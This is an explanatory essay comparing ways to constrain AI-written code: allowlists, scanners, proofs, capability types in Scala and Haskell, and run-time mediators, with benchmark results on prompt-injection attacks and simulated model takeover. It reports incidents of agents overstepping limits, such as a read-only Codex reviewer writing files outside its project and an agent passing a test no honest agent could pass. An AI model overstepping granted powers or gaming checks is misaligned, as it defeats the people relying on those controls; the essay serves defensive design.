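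Victor Stinner, a developer of Python itself, spent three years building a sandbox inside the Python interpreter, despite warnings from other developers. In *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013), he wrote that he considered it "broken by design". In *Challenge* (2016), he told someone starting a similar project that he too had begun by adding more and more items to a blacklist, and advised running the whole interpreter inside a sandbox instead. His advice counts against relying on a syntax-tree allowlist alone, since an accepted program still runs in an ordinary interpreter unless something outside the interpreter limits it.

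Models also write awkward code even when no attacker is involved. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes a checkpoint for model-written control programs that makes 29 checks on the syntax tree without running the code. Six concern security, including checks on imports, file access and Python's internal attributes. The models occasionally stored data on a function object to keep it between calls, which a checker that looks only at imports and calls would miss. The checkpoint catches this because it lets a program set attributes only on listed objects.

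Most commercial and open-source security scanners work like denylists, because they look for known dangerous patterns. Bandit runs a set of security checks over a Python syntax tree, and Semgrep matches written rules against source code. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran both on 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets. Neither tool reported anything in 654 of them. A language model then looked for flaws in those samples, and a second agent built on the same model tried to exploit each suspected flaw inside an isolated container. The second agent fully or partly succeeded in 95 samples, or 14.5% of the 654.

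That figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary generated code is exploitable, because the datasets consist of security-sensitive and deliberately vulnerable code. It could also be too low for the samples tested, since the model may have missed some flaws. The more useful finding is that the scanners had no warning for several kinds of flaw that the agent often confirmed, such as predictable random numbers and weak password hashing. Neither flaw makes a program open a connection or touch a file it shouldn't, so an allowlist of effects would miss them too.

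Scanners also raise false alarms. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that most have high false-positive rates. It also reports that Semgrep and CodeQL, a tool that follows data from one function to another, often give different verdicts from experts on model-written code. A stricter threshold would not solve both problems, because a tool that warns more readily usually raises more false alarms.

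### Why every sound check refuses some safe programs

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. His theorem covers any such property that some programs have and others lack.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it sends the sales file. Given any program P that sends nothing, one can write a program Q that runs P and then sends the file. Q sends the file exactly when P finishes, so a perfect checker could determine whether P ever finishes by checking Q. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

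Let S be the set of programs that obey the rule and A the set that a checker accepts. The checker is sound if every program in A is also in S:

A ⊆ S

Rice's theorem means that a checker which always reaches a verdict cannot have A = S. If it is sound, at least one safe program lies outside A. For example, the allowlist refuses the sales program with these lines at the end, where `upload` sends data to another machine:

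```python
if len(totals) < 0:
    upload(totals)
```

The length of a dictionary is never negative, so the upload never happens. A better checker could detect this and accept the program, but it would still fail to recognise some other safe program. Running a program for long enough may reveal a leak, but it can't show that the program will never leak.

No check can decide for every program whether it will act safely, but an allowlist check can always decide whether a program's text contains anything unlisted. It rejects harmless programs that use unlisted syntax, and it is sound only if every listed item does no more than the list's author believes.

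The theorem applies to languages powerful enough to express any computation. The small reporting language has no loops and only a few operations, so a checker can determine exactly what each program does. The theorem also doesn't establish how many safe programs a sound check has to reject. The share could be one in a million or nearly all, and only tests on real programs can measure it.

### STELP

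*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from the bank Capital One, is a rare case where researchers measured both sides of this trade-off. The system parses the model's program into a syntax tree and checks it against a configurable subset of Python, called a safe grammar. If the tree passes, the system walks through it and executes each node with a function for that node type, such as assignment or call, instead of passing the original text to the interpreter. These functions add controls that the model's code cannot remove, such as limits on loop iterations and time. Calls to outside tools go through a separate proxy service.

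To test safety, Shinde and colleagues built a dataset called InjectedHumanEval. Its 164 safe samples come from HumanEval, a standard set of small Python exercises. To create unsafe samples, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to insert flaws from twelve classes, including endless loops, deadlocks, access to exposed files, and execution of code fetched from elsewhere. Human reviewers removed the failed attempts, which left 470 unsafe samples.

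They ran the same 634 samples through CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that looks for insecure patterns.

| Measure | STELP | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe samples blocked | 100% | 68% |
| Safe samples allowed | 98.1% | 93% |

STELP blocked more of the unsafe code and also refused less of the safe code. This apparent exception to the trade-off between the two is partly due to how the researchers wrote the allowlist. They gave STELP the smallest set of permissions that let the safe samples run, then tuned it slightly. A high pass rate on those samples was therefore almost guaranteed, and it doesn't predict the rate on new programs. HumanEval exercises mostly manipulate numbers, lists and text, so the allowlist could be very short. It leaves out `open`, the `csv` library and the `with` statement, so STELP in this configuration would refuse the honest version of the sales program.

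The test also put CodeShield at a disadvantage, because it covers only two of the twelve classes, according to the researchers' own comparison of features. For instance, it has no rule for endless loops, which make up 50 of the unsafe samples.

Of the 470 blocks, 311 were for a function outside the allowlist, 70 for an obvious endless loop and only 22 for a forbidden import. Another 30 ended in what look like ordinary program errors, such as a wrong type or division by zero. Counting these 30 as successful blocks makes sense if the aim is to stop faulty code, but they are weak evidence that the allowlist catches dangerous code.

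STELP also differs from a strict checkpoint in that it can refuse a program after part of it has run, because it makes some checks only as it reaches each node in the tree. In one of the researchers' examples, a program searches Wikipedia, adds a result to a database, and then tries to open a network connection. STELP stops it at the last step, after the search and the database entry. If a program leaked data through two permitted tool calls and then made a forbidden one, the leak would be complete before STELP refused. A designer could prevent this by checking every call in the tree before executing any of them, at least where the tree shows which function each call will reach.

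Software that reimplements parts of a language risks changing what programs do. To test for this, Shinde and colleagues chose 361 programs that fitted the configuration from a public dataset of Python code with known outputs. STELP produced the expected output for every one, which shows that executing the tree node by node preserved the meaning of programs the system accepts.

A speed test ran 262 programs from the same dataset 30 times each in both STELP and ordinary Python. STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean of 4.93 milliseconds. A few slow programs raised the mean, the worst of which took 520 milliseconds longer. Loops add more delay than other common statements because STELP repeats its controls on each pass. The typical delay would hardly matter for an agent that spends seconds waiting for a model or a database, but a program that processes millions of sales rows might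 run much more slowly.

### Programs that carry a proof

A syntax-tree allowlist accepts or rejects each construct largely regardless of its purpose. It can require `open` to name one fixed file, but it can't easily accept a file name that the program computes, even if the name is always a permitted one, which a proof can show.

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in 1997. The user who wants to run a program publishes a safety policy. The user's software then turns the program and the policy into a logical formula, called a verification condition, which is true only if the program obeys the policy. The program's author supplies a proof of the formula, and a small checker on the user's side verifies it. Finding the proof may take great effort, but checking it is mechanical, and the user doesn't have to trust the author. If someone alters the program on the way, the formula changes too,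 and the program passes only if the proof still shows that it is safe.

Requiring proofs doesn't remove the limit set by Rice's theorem. The checker still rejects safe programs that have no proof in its logical system, and those whose proofs nobody finds. But the hard search for a proof moves to the program's author, who may have far more computing power and knows why the program is supposed to be safe.

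Linux already uses a related method on a great many computers. It lets administrators load small programs, written for a system called eBPF, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or monitor performance. A faulty program there could crash or compromise the whole machine, so the eBPF verifier checks each program before it is loaded. The verifier works through the program's possible paths, tracking the type and possible range of the value in each register. It rejects the program if it can't establish that every memory access stays within bounds and that the program will end, or if the analysis exceeds a fixed limit.

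The kernel works out for itself whether an eBPF program is safe, so the program's author doesn't send a proof. eBPF still shows that a fail-closed check on untrusted code can run in everyday use. However, developers regularly have to rewrite safe programs before the verifier will accept them. The verifier is also large and has had serious bugs. In 2021, researchers found that it tracked the range of some numbers incorrectly, which could let a local user run code of their choice in the kernel. A proof checker can be much smaller than this kind of analyser, which was part of the appeal of Necula's design.

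The division of labour suits language models, with the provider's model finding the proof and the customer's computer checking it. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) presents an early prototype of this plan called PC3, which uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The user picks a safety property from a list, such as "no file path may lead outside its folder". PC3 lets generated code reach the file system only through a few functions, including ones that open, read and write files. It attaches the property to these functions as preconditions, which are conditions that must hold before a call. The model has to write code for which Dafny can prove every precondition. If the proof fails, PC3 returns the errors to the model, allowing up to five attempts.

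Kamran and colleagues tested GPT-4 on one task, joining an externally supplied file name to a fixed folder. Its code in ordinary Python worked but accepted names that lead outside the folder. Its first attempt in Dafny passed the verifier, using about 3,350 tokens, which cost 11 cents.

The comparison shows little about the value of proofs themselves, because the Dafny prompt listed the safety conditions and the Python prompt did not. Listing them there might have improved the Python code too. The Dafny solution also met the rule by adding its own preconditions, which require the caller to supply a safe file name. If unverified code calls the function, the name goes unchecked. Contradictory preconditions would be worse, since no call could satisfy them and the verifier would accept anything that followed. Kamran and colleagues tested for such contradictions separately.

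*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for Rocq, a widely used proof checker. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that models could write proofs of any size. The main theorem states that a compiler preserves the meaning of programs that finish. The result suggests that writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle than deciding what to prove. However, the researchers supplied a template and guided the model, so the result doesn't show that a model can attach a proof to each program on demand.

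A verifier checks only the property it is given. In PC3, people translated each safety property into preconditions by hand, and an error in the translation would produce a valid proof of the wrong claim. The trusted base therefore includes the translation and the file functions as well as the verifier. A proof that the sales program opens only `sales.csv` would also not show where the rows go afterwards. Languages that track capabilities build some of these conditions into their types, so the model doesn't have to write a separate proof for them.

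### Ordinary code as the judge

Instead of using lists and proofs, a company could ask a second model whether a program looks safe. That would be more flexible, since a model can recognise a dangerous purpose behind unfamiliar code. Supporters of deterministic gates argue that a model shouldn't make the final decision.

In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) argues that an unpredictable component can't be a trustworthy control on another. His system, Rel(AI)Build, manages the files that configure coding agents and screens their shell commands, using only ordinary code such as hashes, pattern matching and fixed sequences of steps. It won't install an agent whose definition lists tools above the agent's permission level. Madatha argues that persuasive wording in a prompt can't override a block, because the checks don't interpret language.

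Determinism alone doesn't make a gate correct, though. A faulty pattern produces the same wrong result every time, which helps an attacker who has found the gap. Madatha's system screens commands with a blocklist drawn from past attacks, so it can miss harmful commands that aren't on the list. In his tests it caught all 10 altered files, all 15 agents with excessive permissions and all 20 forbidden command strings. He points out that he built these cases to be caught, and that the results don't measure performance in the field. The gates also depend on the coding tool that runs them. Rel(AI)Build can write permission rules for seven such tools, but several of them barely enforce the rules.

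*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) provides better evidence about model judges. It studies agents that improve their own instructions. One model proposes changes to a prompt, another reviews them, and software keeps the changes that raise a test score. These checks apply to prompts rather than programs, but in both cases the question is whether a model's approval should be enough.

Wahi compared a model judge with human experts on code quality and found that the judge often rewarded code for looking tidy. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it used, a fault that would eventually crash the service. The human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a library that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive. A program that leaks data might well score highly too if it has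 clean names and helpful comments.

Rewriting the judge's instructions four times didn't improve its agreement with the reference scores, but requiring it to give reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Most of the reference scores came from a model calibrated on human ratings, so these figures measure agreement with people only indirectly.

Wahi's answer is to put mechanical checks ahead of the reviewing model. If M(p) is 1 when a proposed change p passes every mechanical check, and T(p) is 1 when the model approves it, the system applies the change only if:

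M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

The model can reject something that the mechanical checks allow, but it can't approve something that they reject. The same rule would suit a code checkpoint. If the mechanical check is sound, adding a model that can only reject programs keeps it sound, because even a poor model could do no worse than block safe programs.

Over about fifty rounds of changes, Wahi's gates logged 13 rejections or reversions:

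| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Test score fell after the change | 6 |
| Change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many added examples | 2 |
| Scoring instructions replaced by a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed a test that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

The clearest case against trusting the reviewer is that it approved all six changes that lowered the score. One of them cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system found these drops by applying each change, measuring the result and then undoing the change. That works for a prompt under test, but not for a program that has already sent a customer file. Some of the test suites also use a model judge for scoring, so the six reversions didn't depend on deterministic code alone.

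The remaining seven also call for some caution. The two rejections for too many examples are consistent with a mismatch in the rules, because the proposing model's instructions allowed three examples while the gate allowed one. Wahi also counts the placeholder among the gates' catches but elsewhere credits a human audit with finding it. In that incident, the judge had lost its instructions and returned text that the scoring software couldn't read. Although every part of that software was deterministic, it failed open by filling in a default score of 3 out of 5. That score happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores, so the system promoted the broken prompt as an improvement.

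Wahi still keeps a model as reviewer, because no mechanical rule can determine whether a change will generalise to new cases. Similarly, an allowlist can't check whether the sales program totals the right column. The scan for instructions to read files or run commands matches known phrasings, and Wahi acknowledges that a change with the same effect in different words would pass.

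## Writing in languages that limit what code can reach

A syntax-tree allowlist for Python has to exclude every mechanism that lets a program call a function without naming it. A designer can instead have the model write in a language where code affects the outside world only through values it receives. A sales program that never received network access then has no way to open a connection, however the model writes it. The designer doesn't have to list the dangerous functions, and the compiler, the software that checks source text and prepares it to run, can reject the leaking version before it runs.

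### Starting with no powers

In the reporting language with four operations, for example, the designer starts with no effects and adds them one at a time. If the manager later wants to save the totals, the designer could add an operation that writes a table to `report.csv`, and would have to consider only what that operation makes possible, alone and in combination with the other four. An operation that can write to any file would be more useful, but a program could use it to put customer rows in a folder that a web server publishes.

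A limited language needs a new operation for every request its designer didn't foresee. A manager who asks for the median sale gets nothing until someone extends the language. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that compiles bibliographies and must use only entries from DBLP, a public database of computer science publications. An agent that can run ordinary code can write an invented entry straight into the file. If the designer provides only a tool that fetches an entry and saves it in one step, the agent can't add invented ones. But it can't use code to find the earliest paper either, so the model has to read the entries one by one.

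They avoid this by embedding a small language in a large one. An embedded language is a library that uses its host's arithmetic, lists, functions and type checker, and adds only the effects its designer chose. The bibliography language adds three operations, which search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to the file. The append operation accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, which agent code can obtain only by fetching an entry. The agent can sort, filter and compare entries with any code that has no effects.

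Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 bibliography tasks with Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 925 citations had the wrong authors, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an agent that searched the web and wrote the citations itself. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the types, because an agent that could fetch complete DBLP records might have made fewer mistakes without them. The types also can't ensure that a citation suits the topic.

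Odersky and colleagues considered designing a new language for agents but chose Scala, an established one. They argue that people need to read and edit an agent's code, and that models need human-written examples to learn from. A new language would need a large investment to match the support that popular languages have. This objection is weaker against an embedded language, since the model may already know the host language and has to learn only a few operations.

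### Capabilities in Scala's types

Odersky and colleagues call their system TACIT. Its capabilities are ordinary objects that a program can store and pass around. For example, a `FileSystem` object gives access to one folder, and a `Network` object gives access to a list of hosts.

Older capability languages, such as E and Joe-E, enforce these limits only while a program runs. Scala 3 has an experimental feature called capture checking that enforces many of them earlier, by recording capabilities in types. A value captures a capability if it holds on to it and could use it later. The type of a function lists what it captures in braces, so a function that takes some text and writes it to a file `f` has this type:

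String ->{f} Unit

`Unit` means that the function returns nothing useful. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no braces, captures nothing and is called pure. It can compute but cannot write a file, print or contact another machine. The compiler usually works out the capture sets itself, so the model rarely has to write them.

Suppose the company's application has capabilities called `sales`, `screen` and `network`, the last of which it needs for other work. It could accept model-written code only if the code captures nothing beyond `sales` and `screen`:

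```scala
def run(program: () ->{sales, screen} Unit) = program()

run { () =>
  val rows = sales.readLines()
  screen.show(totalByRegion(rows))
  network.post(address, rows)
}
```

The line that begins with `network` sends the rows away. Without it, the code captures `sales` and `screen`, which matches the type that `run` expects. With it, the code also captures `network`. If C is the set of capabilities that the code captures and G is the set that the company grants, the compiler requires:

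C ⊆ G

Here C contains `network` and G does not, so the compiler reports a type error and nothing runs. The model can't avoid this error by renaming `network` or using it inside a helper function, because the compiler tracks the capability along with the value. If the application had no `network` capability, the compiler would reject the line for using an unknown name.

Capture sets record what code might use, so the compiler would reject this program even if the last line were in a branch that never ran.

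The types can also limit how long a program keeps a capability. In TACIT, a program requests access to a folder and receives a `FileSystem` object that is valid only inside one block of code. If the block returned a function that reads a file later, the function's type would include a capability that doesn't exist outside the block, and the compiler would reject it. The types can't establish whether a particular path lies inside the folder, so TACIT checks that at run time.

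The sales example simplifies TACIT. In the interface that Odersky and colleagues publish, ordinary agent code can request network access and supply the list of hosts itself, so the types would not stop the leak if `sales.csv` were an ordinary file. To prevent it, the company would have to remove the network function from the library or mark the file as classified, which would allow only pure functions to work on its contents.

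### What safe mode removes

Capture sets restrict a program only if the program cannot discard them, and full Scala offers several ways to do so. A programmer can use a cast to make the compiler treat a value as having a different type, which may omit a capability that the value still holds. A program can also use reflection to look up functions by name while it runs, as in Python.

TACIT therefore compiles agent code in Scala's safe mode, a restricted version of the language without unchecked casts, reflection, annotations that silence compiler warnings, or a module of deliberately unsafe features. Safe mode also requires capture checking and makes the compiler track changes to stored data. Agent code may use global functions and objects only if their own code is safe, which excludes library functions with untracked effects. Scala's ordinary global `print` functions are unavailable, so TACIT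 supplies versions that require a capability.

These restrictions leave most of the language in place, so agents can still write loops, recursive functions and functions that take other functions as arguments. CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents from Debenedetti and colleagues that tracks data while a program runs, limits agents to a subset of Python in which they can't use recursion or define functions.

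### Tests of the Scala system

Odersky and colleagues tested safety on a software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 increasingly sophisticated planted instructions, for 120 trials, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or posed as someone in authority. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output. They ran each model through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets marked as classified and once with them as plain text.

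Neither model leaked any secrets when they were classified. When the secrets were in plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted instruction but leaked secrets in 2 of the 11 malicious requests. MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in 3 of the 120 trials with planted instructions and in 8 of the 11 malicious requests. The design should prevent every leak, so it is more informative that the agents could still do ordinary tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of these with the protection and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. The researchers suggest that Sonnet did worse without protection partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack.

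TACIT was also tested on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants instructions in an agent's emails, bank records, web pages and travel listings. Across two models and 1,926 trials, AgentDojo counted one attack as successful. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended the attacker's hotel, and the benchmark counted that mention as a success for the attacker.

TACIT's usefulness on AgentDojo was less consistent. Odersky and colleagues describe it as comparable to CaMeL's, using figures that CaMeL's developers published. TACIT did better than CaMeL in two of the four areas with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but worse in all four with o4-mini, where it completed 52.9% of office tasks against CaMeL's 81.4%.

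The researchers tested whether writing typed code makes agents less capable by comparing it with the usual method, in which a model calls one tool at a time. They used simulated customer service tasks from τ²-bench, running each task ten times, and real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite.

| Model and task | Ordinary tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
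| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, software faults | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The gains in customer service are small but appear in every row. The researchers attribute these gains to the clearer structure of typed results and to the compiler's error messages. They attribute the small loss on software faults to tasks that rely on shell commands, which are awkward to express through the capability library.

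### Effects in Haskell's types

Zhou and colleagues use Haskell, in which a program's type shows whether it can have effects. A program of type `Int` only computes a whole number. Functions that read files or contact other machines produce actions of type `IO`, which a program can carry out only if its own type allows it. If an application asks a model for an `Int` and the model writes code that deletes files and then returns 120, the types don't match and the code never runs.

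A useful agent needs some effects, so the designer defines a new type that permits only those. For the sales file, a type called `SalesIO` could come with two operations:

```haskell
readSales :: SalesIO [Row]
showTable :: [(String, Double)] -> SalesIO ()
```

The double colon means "has type", and `()` means the operation returns no useful result. The company asks the model for a program of type `SalesIO ()`. The safe version reads the rows, computes the totals with ordinary functions and shows the table. The leaking version also has to call a networking function, which has type `IO`, and Haskell does not allow an `IO` action as a step in `SalesIO`.

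Haskell also has loopholes. The function `unsafePerformIO` carries out effects inside code whose type rules them out. Programmers use it for special purposes, such as wrapping libraries written in other languages, but it would let code bypass the limits that types impose. In 2012, Terei and colleagues described Safe Haskell, a version of the language without such features. A compiler option enforces it.

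Zhou and colleagues built a Haskell library called Elba that sends a request to a model, checks the returned program against the expected type, and runs it only if it passes. The program can itself call a model, which lets an agent look at some data before deciding what to do next. Each nested call has to fit the type of the code around it, so a sub-agent can receive fewer powers than its parent but never more.

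Any property the host language guarantees for well-typed programs provably also holds for programs that contain calls to a model. The proof replaces each call with an ordinary function that obtains code, checks its type and runs it. It assumes nothing about how the model behaves, but it does assume that the language provides the guarantee and that the type checker works correctly.

Elba can also confine an agent to a folder. File operations require a value of type `Path`, which agent code can't build from plain text, and the library checks at run time that each new path stays inside the folder. The researchers contrast this with rules that match the text of shell commands. In March 2026, a fault in the coding agent Claude Code caused it to check only the first of several chained commands against its rules. Elba avoids such faults because it gives the agent no shell.

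Zhou and colleagues ran their main security test on AgentDojo's tasks based on the messaging service Slack. In this test, the types only ensured that agent code acted through LIO, an established Haskell library that labels data with its source and checks the labels while the program runs. Once an agent had read untrusted data, LIO let it do only what the source of that data could do.

All four models resisted every ordinary attack even without these rules, so the standard benchmark could not show whether the rules helped. The researchers then simulated a fully compromised model by replacing a sub-agent's entire instructions with the attacker's text whenever the sub-agent received data containing an attack. They ran 735 trials on each model with the rules and 735 without them.

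| Model | Attacks resisted, no rules | Attacks resisted, rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Simulating a takeover gives better evidence than a test in which the model may refuse the attacker, because it shows what happens after the model has failed. The rules also greatly reduced the share of tasks completed, from 67–76% to 40–48%. Zhou and colleagues reply that the rules can still serve as a filter, with a person approving legitimate actions that the rules block. In tests without the simulated takeover, Elba under its rules completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did under its own, but took about three times as long.

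### Checking code where it will run

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the Scala work and comes from a team that includes Odersky and other developers of TACIT. A programmer leaves a gap in an ordinary Scala program by writing `agent[T](task)`, where `T` is the type of result the program needs and `task` is a request in English. When the running program reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it. LACUNA then compiles that code as if a programmer had typed it there.

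The model's code can use only the variables and functions in scope, so the programmer can grant powers precisely. For example, one stage of a program might have a file capability in scope and the next stage a network capability. Code written for the first stage could then read the file but not send anything. TACIT instead gives agents the same library at every step.

The compiler also accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one of the researchers' examples, a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. Its code subtracts the 50 correctly but then returns a sentence. Python would subtract the 50 before reaching the problem, leaving the balance at 50. LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. An accepted program can still fail halfway for other reasons, such as a lost connection.

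LACUNA is a working system, and its developers report that it passed about 400 tests of valid and faulty code. On τ²-bench, however, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA, compared with 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call these results "on par", which seems generous for a gap of 14 percentage points. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 29.1% and 33.2%. They also report 27.1% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, and conclude that type checking does not reduce accuracy. That test didn't compare LACUNA with ordinary tool calls, so it can't support the conclusion.

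LACUNA also blocked slightly fewer attacks than TACIT: 8 attacks succeeded in 1,898 AgentDojo trials with the two models used to test TACIT. Zhao and colleagues explain that the compiler can't stop an attacker who persuades a model to misuse a capability the task needs. If the sales program may email the manager, for example, the types alone won't ensure that the email contains only totals.

### Effect bounds for whole workflows

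In one incident, an agent that OpenAI's Codex had assigned to review code without changing anything generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the project. In *ETAS*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that programmers need to see what each agent in a larger workflow may do, as well as what it returns. Their language, ETAS, has built-in declarations for agents, tools and workflows, and each declaration lists the effects that may reach its caller. If a reviewing agent's declaration allows only reading, the compiler rejects a version of the agent that writes.

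ETAS can also restrict the order of effects. This rule requires a request for approval before any change to a repository, a store of program code:

```
Approval.request >> Repo.apply
```

The compiler summarises every sequence of requests that a workflow might make. It accepts the workflow if all the sequences obey the rule and rejects it if none do. If only some obey, the design adds a monitor that blocks forbidden requests at run time. The rule requires only a request for approval, after which it permits any number of changes. A separate test in the program has to check that the answer was yes, and the design leaves the surrounding system to check whether a person agreed to a particular change.

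Most languages with effect types stop recording an effect once local code has handled it. Suppose a programmer tests the reviewing agent in a preview mode that intercepts and discards each write. In those languages, the agent then appears to have no write effect, although it would change files outside the preview. ETAS keeps the attempted write in its summary, so the compiler can still reject it.

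Tan and colleagues prove these guarantees for a small core version of the language. They have also written a compiler and interpreter and used them to build a coding agent. But their feature comparison with other languages rates the full design of ETAS, and their safety tests of the prototype are small. In ten scripted scenarios, part of the coding agent finished or refused as expected. The compiler also correctly accepted two short valid programs and rejected four short faulty ones. Because the scripts supplied the model's replies, these tests show that the checks work on chosen cases, but not how well the language would constrain a model that looks for gaps.

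### What the guarantee depends on

All of these designs move trust from the model to other software. In TACIT, that software includes the Scala compiler, the capability library and the software that runs the compiled code. The compiler is far larger than a twenty-line syntax-tree check, and capture checking is still experimental. Machine-checked proofs cover capture checking's basic type system, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a further proof to show that safe mode provides the protection they describe.

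The library needs just as much care. Its developers may use unsafe features internally, for instance to cache results. They mark such code as safe, and the compiler accepts the mark without verifying it, so a hidden effect in a function marked this way would cause no type error. The reusable part of TACIT's library is about 1,000 lines long, short enough for a security team to review closely.

Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by building Elba on LIO, an existing system for tracking data. Researchers have studied LIO for years and proved important properties of it. By contrast, LACUNA needs an addition to the Scala compiler that lets a running program compile new code, and ETAS needs an entirely new compiler, which few people have had the chance to test.

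The types also don't restrict other programs that agent code starts. If TACIT allows an agent to run a command-line tool, that tool can do whatever the operating system permits. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and running the whole system in a sandbox.

### Existing code and unfamiliar languages

Companies already have tools in Python, JavaScript and other languages, and each needs a description in the new language before an agent can use it. Odersky and colleagues argue that writing these descriptions takes less work than rewriting the tools. The agent itself can stay in any language because it only submits Scala snippets. The typed descriptions for the airline and retail tests were a few hundred lines each, about as long as the JSON descriptions they replaced, and models can help write them.

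A wrapper gives the compiler a description of a tool, but the compiler can't check that the tool behaves as described. Elba's strongest guarantee covers the whole application only if programmers write all of it in Haskell. AgentDojo's tools are written in Python, so the researchers' test had to connect them to Haskell, and the type checker couldn't check the Python code.

Models are also trained on far less Scala or Haskell than Python, which may be one reason the compiler rejects some of their code. In TACIT's customer service tests, between 0.3% and 7.9% of snippets needed another attempt. LACUNA's rejection rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash was 8.6% on research questions and 22.4% on retail conversations. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it ranged from 3.2% on retail tasks to 89% on telecom tasks, where most of the agent's turns made no progress. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the shortage of Scala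 in training data is part of the cause. None of these tests had the same agent write both Scala and Python under the same rules, so they can't show how many rejections are due to the unfamiliar language and how many to the strict compiler.

Stronger models seem to have much less trouble with unfamiliar syntax. In Elba's tests, the four models averaged 0.13 extra attempts per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs used up all their attempts. Retries took 3.4% of the total time. The syntax caused these models few problems compared with the security rules, which blocked many tasks they could otherwise have completed.

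## Limiting what the program can do when it runs

TACIT's developers recommend a sandbox as a supplement to its types. Some researchers would not rely on the program's text for safety at all.

### The case against relying on the text

Hu and colleagues start from the idea that developers can now maintain a specification instead of patching a program, and have a model rewrite the program whenever the specification, the hardware or the workload changes. Any approval based on the program's text must then be repeated for each version. If a model rewrites the sales program every week, the company has 52 programs a year to approve. Its rule that customer rows must stay inside the company never changes, so a limit on the program's effects has to be written only once.

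This saves little work when the check is a syntax-tree allowlist, which software can repeat in moments. It saves more when the check is human review or a proof, because each new version of the program needs its own proof.

They also argue that a proof about a program on an idealised machine holds for the real one only if the description of the machine is complete, the compiler is correct, and the file that runs is the one that passed. If any of these assumptions is false, the program acts anyway, without warning. A check made when the program tries to act examines the actual request, including any address the program has just read from a settings file. A program that never affects anything outside itself does no harm, whatever its code contains.

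Hu and colleagues accept that a system verified down to a trusted model of the machine would be safe without a run-time check, but they doubt that anyone can verify code this fully when a possibly hostile AI model keeps rewriting it.

### A mediator that holds every effect

Their example is a device driver, the software that turns an operating system's requests into commands for hardware such as a disk. The model-written driver has no access to the disk. It can only propose commands to a mediator, a fixed program written by people, which alone can carry them out. A disk write takes five steps:

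1. The kernel sends its request to the mediator, which passes it to the driver.
2. The driver asks which places in the disk's queue are free. The mediator answers and attaches a sealed ticket, which the driver cannot forge and which expires.
3. The driver returns one proposed command with the ticket.
4. The mediator checks that the ticket is still valid and compares the command with the specification and with its own copy of the request.
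5. If everything matches, the mediator performs the command, reads the result from the disk and logs it. If anything differs, nothing reaches the disk.

The specification divides the parts of a command into those that the request fixes and those that the driver may choose. Let r be the request, c the proposed command, and P(g) the set of permitted values for a free part g. The mediator performs c only if:

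c.f = r.f for every fixed part f, and c.g ∈ P(g) for every free part g

Suppose the kernel asks to write eight blocks of data to disk, starting at block 100, and a faulty or hostile driver proposes block 200 instead.

| Part of the command | Request | Proposal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Write | Write | Matches |
| First block | 100 | 200 | Refused |
| Number of blocks | 8 | 8 | Matches |
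| Source in memory | Area B | Area B | Matches |
| Place in queue | Driver's choice | A free place | Permitted |

Other safeguards would miss this error, which would overwrite someone's data. Memory-protection hardware would allow it because the driver used the correct source area. A monitor without the original request would allow it because block 200 is a legal address. A test suite might not cover that block.

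The checks compared here differ in two ways. A check can run when someone admits a program or each time the program acts, and it can test whether an action is allowed or whether it is correct.

| | Is it allowed? | Is it what the specification requires? |
|---|---|---|
| At admission, once per version | Static allowlists, the eBPF verifier | Proofs about the program |
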